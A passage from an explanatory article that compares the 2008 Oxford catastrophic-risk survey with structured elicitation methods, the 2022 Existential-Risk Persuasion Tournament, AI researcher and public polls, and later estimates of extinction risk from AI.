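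The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is newer and does not aim at agreement. Experts first study the question and make a private estimate. They then discuss their differences directly, which lets them discover that they have read the question differently or that one of them knows something the others don't. Afterwards each expert submits a final estimate anonymously, and the organisers combine the estimates mathematically.

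Either procedure would have dealt with several of the Oxford survey's faults. A facilitator could have asked whether a blank meant zero, and participants in a discussion would soon have asked whether deaths in a war run by an AI count as deaths from AI. A good interviewer can also get an answer from someone who thinks the question absurd. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many rejected the idea at first. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and what properties such a disease would need. By the end only one expert still called it impossible, and that expert now argued that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The Oxford survey's median estimate for the same event was 5%, but anyone who shared the experts' first reaction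 could have left the answer blank.

Structured methods have their own weaknesses. A Delphi panellist with an unusual view has to do extra work to defend it, and may give in to avoid that work. Open discussion can push a group towards the views of its most extreme members. Convergence doesn't prove accuracy, and experts don't always converge. In a 2014 Delphi study of liver disease caused by hepatitis C, their probability estimates stayed too far apart for consensus. The Delphi method also doesn't correct selection bias. A perfect Delphi study with the same participants would have given Sandberg and Bostrom a clearer account of what those participants thought, but critics could still have questioned whether the people who chose to attend were a representative sample.

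### The authors' caution and the case for an informal poll

Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and warned that its medians should be taken with a "grain of salt". Sandberg was blunter in the blog post of 24 July 2008, writing that asking people to estimate likelihoods will "invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". Mixing up probability with concern is a separate problem from the other two. For example, a participant who wanted governments to spend more on AI safety might have written 5% to express how much the subject mattered, without considering whether the probability was one in twenty.

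The workshop on 21 July, which Sandberg and Bostrom both attended, recommended that governments use more demanding methods to assess catastrophic risks. According to Tickell, these included the Delphi method, prediction markets (in which people bet on outcomes), exercises in which one team attacks another's plans, and peer review. The workshop also advised governments to consider how institutional agendas and cognitive biases might skew the results. A British official, John Tesh, described how the government was compiling its first National Risk Register by asking roughly 100 people across government which risks to include, then having the same group reach a consensus on them. That exercise looked only five years ahead, while Sandberg and Bostrom's questionnaire covered more than ninety years and used none of the recommended methods.

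The usual defence is that the survey was a poll, which only has to record what people think. *When are self-selected samples worth discussing?* (2014), a post on the New Zealand statistics blog StatsChat, suggests asking whether the answers would still be interesting if nobody outside the sample shared them. The Oxford survey arguably passes this test. At an academic conference on catastrophe in 2008, at least half of the people who answered the overall question put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19% or more, which is worth knowing even if everyone else would have said 1%.

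Rowe and Beard distinguish between using a probability to predict events, to rank priorities, and to give people a provisional figure so that they can start working together. They accept that a simple survey can be a first step where almost no other information exists. The Oxford survey could serve as that first step in 2008, when few researchers had attempted a numerical estimate. But a writer who cites the 19% as the probability of extinction is using it for prediction, and the respondents' sincere belief in the figure isn't enough to justify that use.

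## Later surveys, forecasting tournaments and events since 2008

In 2022 a second group of researchers asked experts for the probability of human extinction by 2100, using the kind of structured procedure that the Oxford survey lacked. They recruited 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, both far below the Oxford survey's 19%.

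### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, in four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down reasons.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and each side tried to persuade the other.
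4. Each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and its members made their final forecasts.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay prizes for accuracy, so they tested bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

"Extinction" in the tournament meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. "Catastrophe" meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population, which is close to the Oxford questionnaire's threshold of a billion deaths. The median forecast for a catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. The extinction medians compare with the Oxford ones as follows:

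| Extinction by 2100 | Oxford participants, 2008 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |

AI had the highest median of the three named causes in all three groups. The tournament's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction by AI at 3%, which suggests they expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. In the Oxford survey, the AI medians for a billion deaths and for extinction were both 5%.

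Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, although participants had a financial reason to persuade each other. In comments under the institute's announcement, several participants suggested that this may have been because they argued in written threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and knew their teammates only by username.

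The tournament also had selection problems, so its lower figures don't prove that the Oxford participants were wrong. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise their estimates.

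Individual forecasts also varied widely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, lists annual risks that can be converted into totals for 2023 to 2100. The totals for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding answers of exactly zero and then the lowest and highest 5% of the rest.

#### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

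By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI test scores, clean energy and nuclear weapons. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

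The results so far give little reason to prefer either the experts' 6% estimate for extinction or the superforecasters' 1%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

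The next large set of forecasting questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. 80,000 Hours used the 2016 survey in its calculation. In 2022 the group wrote to about 4,270 researchers and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 and 2,778 replied, or roughly 15%. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, wrote in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

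In both 2022 and 2023, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given much higher answers.

Like the 5% from the 2016 round, this 5% does not confirm the Oxford survey's 5% for AI, because the questions differed:

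| | Oxford, 2008 | AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | People at a conference on catastrophic risks | Authors from leading AI conferences |
| Outcome | Everyone dies | Everyone dies, or humanity permanently loses power |
| Deadline | 2100 | None |

Suppose an AI researcher answers 5% to the AI Impacts question and thinks that half of that risk is literal extinction and that four fifths of the extinction risk falls before 2100. Their answer to the Oxford question would be 5% × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2%. If the researchers were consistent, their median for the Oxford question would be at most 5% and could be far lower. The 2008 Oxford participants were probably more worried about extinction by AI than AI researchers were 15 years later.

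AI Impacts also tested two variations of its question on randomly chosen groups of respondents. Adding a limit of 100 years left the 2023 median at 5%. Asking only about disasters caused by human inability to control AI raised the median to 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such an outcome. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently changed the answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace acknowledges that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent in this way, and that the respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

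Critics have raised two main objections to the series. The first is that asking about extinction encourages respondents to take the idea seriously, a complaint that appears in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The second is that worried researchers may be more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the group paid respondents $50, and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median estimate of 5%, so committed activists can't explain the result. These details are much better evidence about selection bias than Sandberg and Bostrom could offer, but they don't remove the first objection.

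People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can hold very different views from AI researchers. At a public event at Harvard, attendees answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the programme began, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to slightly different wording, the use of answer bands, and more than two years of AI progress.

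Newer surveys of AI researchers have moved away from asking for probabilities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threat was not their main concern. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the answers were not valuable for their predictive power. The result is compatible with the AI Impacts medians, because people can think a 5% chance of disaster is serious and still name misinformation or job losses first. The UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development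 of the most advanced systems, a policy view that can't be converted into an estimate of extinction.

### The public, and answers given as odds

Estimates from the general public vary even more with the method. In earlier research described by Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, Americans gave a median of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates the same question and got a median of 2%. For extinction from any cause, the graduates' median was 5%, close to the experts' 6%.

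Polls with verbal answers are even harder to compare with the Oxford figures, because one person may use "somewhat likely" to mean 10% and another may use it to mean 60%. YouGov asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk.

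The organisers of the tournament then ran a follow-up survey in which people answered in odds instead of percentages. They first showed respondents ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning during one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Respondents then filled in the missing number in "1 in X":

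| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. A percentage scale encourages answers between 1 and 99, while the examples encourage answers in the thousands or millions. The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

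The odds are not necessarily closer to what people believe, or to the truth. If humanity faced a constant risk of 1 in 15 million every 78 years, it would last more than a billion years on average, roughly a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species. Grace defends the AI Impacts results by arguing that a person who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so such rounding does not explain a median of 5%.

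Nobody has shown how large the effect would be among experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect could reduce the estimates by a factor of a thousand. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, acknowledges in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The Oxford participants answered in percentages, so the same doubt applies to their extinction estimates.

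### Which of the 2008 questions events have answered

About a fifth of the time between the conference and 2100 has passed. At least two disasters since then have each killed at least a million people, the questionnaire's lowest threshold, though one of them is difficult to classify.

Wars have killed more than a million people since 2008, an outcome given a median probability of 98% in the survey. The United Nations human rights office estimates that the Syrian war killed about 307,000 civilians between March 2011 and March 2021. The UN Development Programme attributes 377,000 deaths to the war in Yemen by the end of 2021, including deaths from hunger and disease. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts about 237,000 deaths from organised violence worldwide in 2022, 154,000 in 2023 and 160,000 in 2024. These figures do not overlap and total more than 1.2 million. They include some killings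 by gangs but leave out the soldiers who died in Syria and everyone killed before 2022 in Iraq, Afghanistan, Ethiopia and elsewhere.

COVID-19 also killed more than a million people. Governments have reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO), which estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million in 2020 and 2021, including indirect and unreported deaths. The Oxford survey's median estimate was 60% for a natural pandemic that killed at least a million people and 30% for an engineered one, so which forecast COVID-19 is relevant to depends on the origin of the virus.

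The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals to people, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. The CIA judged in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Most US intelligence agencies judged in 2021, also with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. If an unmodified virus escaped from a laboratory, neither of the questionnaire's labels, "natural" and "engineered", clearly fits the pandemic.

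AIDS killed about 1.3 million people in 2010 alone, so a respondent who counted existing pandemics should have answered the pandemic question with nearly 100%. The median answer was 60%, which suggests that most respondents had new outbreaks in mind.

One outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Suppose one respondent gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance, another gave it 30%, and a reader trusted them equally. If COVID-19 was natural, the reader should now favour the first respondent by two to one, which is only modest evidence. The war result is even weaker, because it favours a forecast of 98% over one of 80% by only about 1.2 to one, and anyone who knew twentieth-century history would have given a high number.

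A disaster could pass one of the survey's thresholds at any time before 2100, so events until then can support its high estimates but can't refute them. No nuclear war, act of nuclear terrorism, nanotech disaster or superintelligent AI has killed a million people since the conference, but this doesn't show that any of those forecasts was wrong.

Humanity's survival since 2008, the only outcome anyone could be alive to record, is almost no help in judging the extinction estimate. If a 19% risk were spread evenly from 2008 to 2100, the chance of surviving until December 2026 would be about 96%. With a 1% risk, it would be about 99.8%. A reader who had thought the two estimates equally likely should now give about 51% to the lower one and 49% to the higher. The shift is smaller if the danger grows over time, as Sandberg expected.

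### Estimates of AI risk in 2026

When the Oxford participants estimated the risk from AI at 5%, researchers did not know how to build general AI, as Yudkowsky told the participants. AI has advanced so far since then that the estimate can't be taken as current expert opinion.

Some researchers now give much higher figures. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without a deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That is at least twice the Oxford survey's median for AI, over about a ninth of the time. Both figures are the opinions of individuals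 who chose to speak publicly, so they don't show what a typical AI researcher believes.

The closest recent counterpart to the Oxford poll took place in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit of people who work on existential risk. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median is higher than the Oxford poll's 19%, but this question also covered permanent disempowerment. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.
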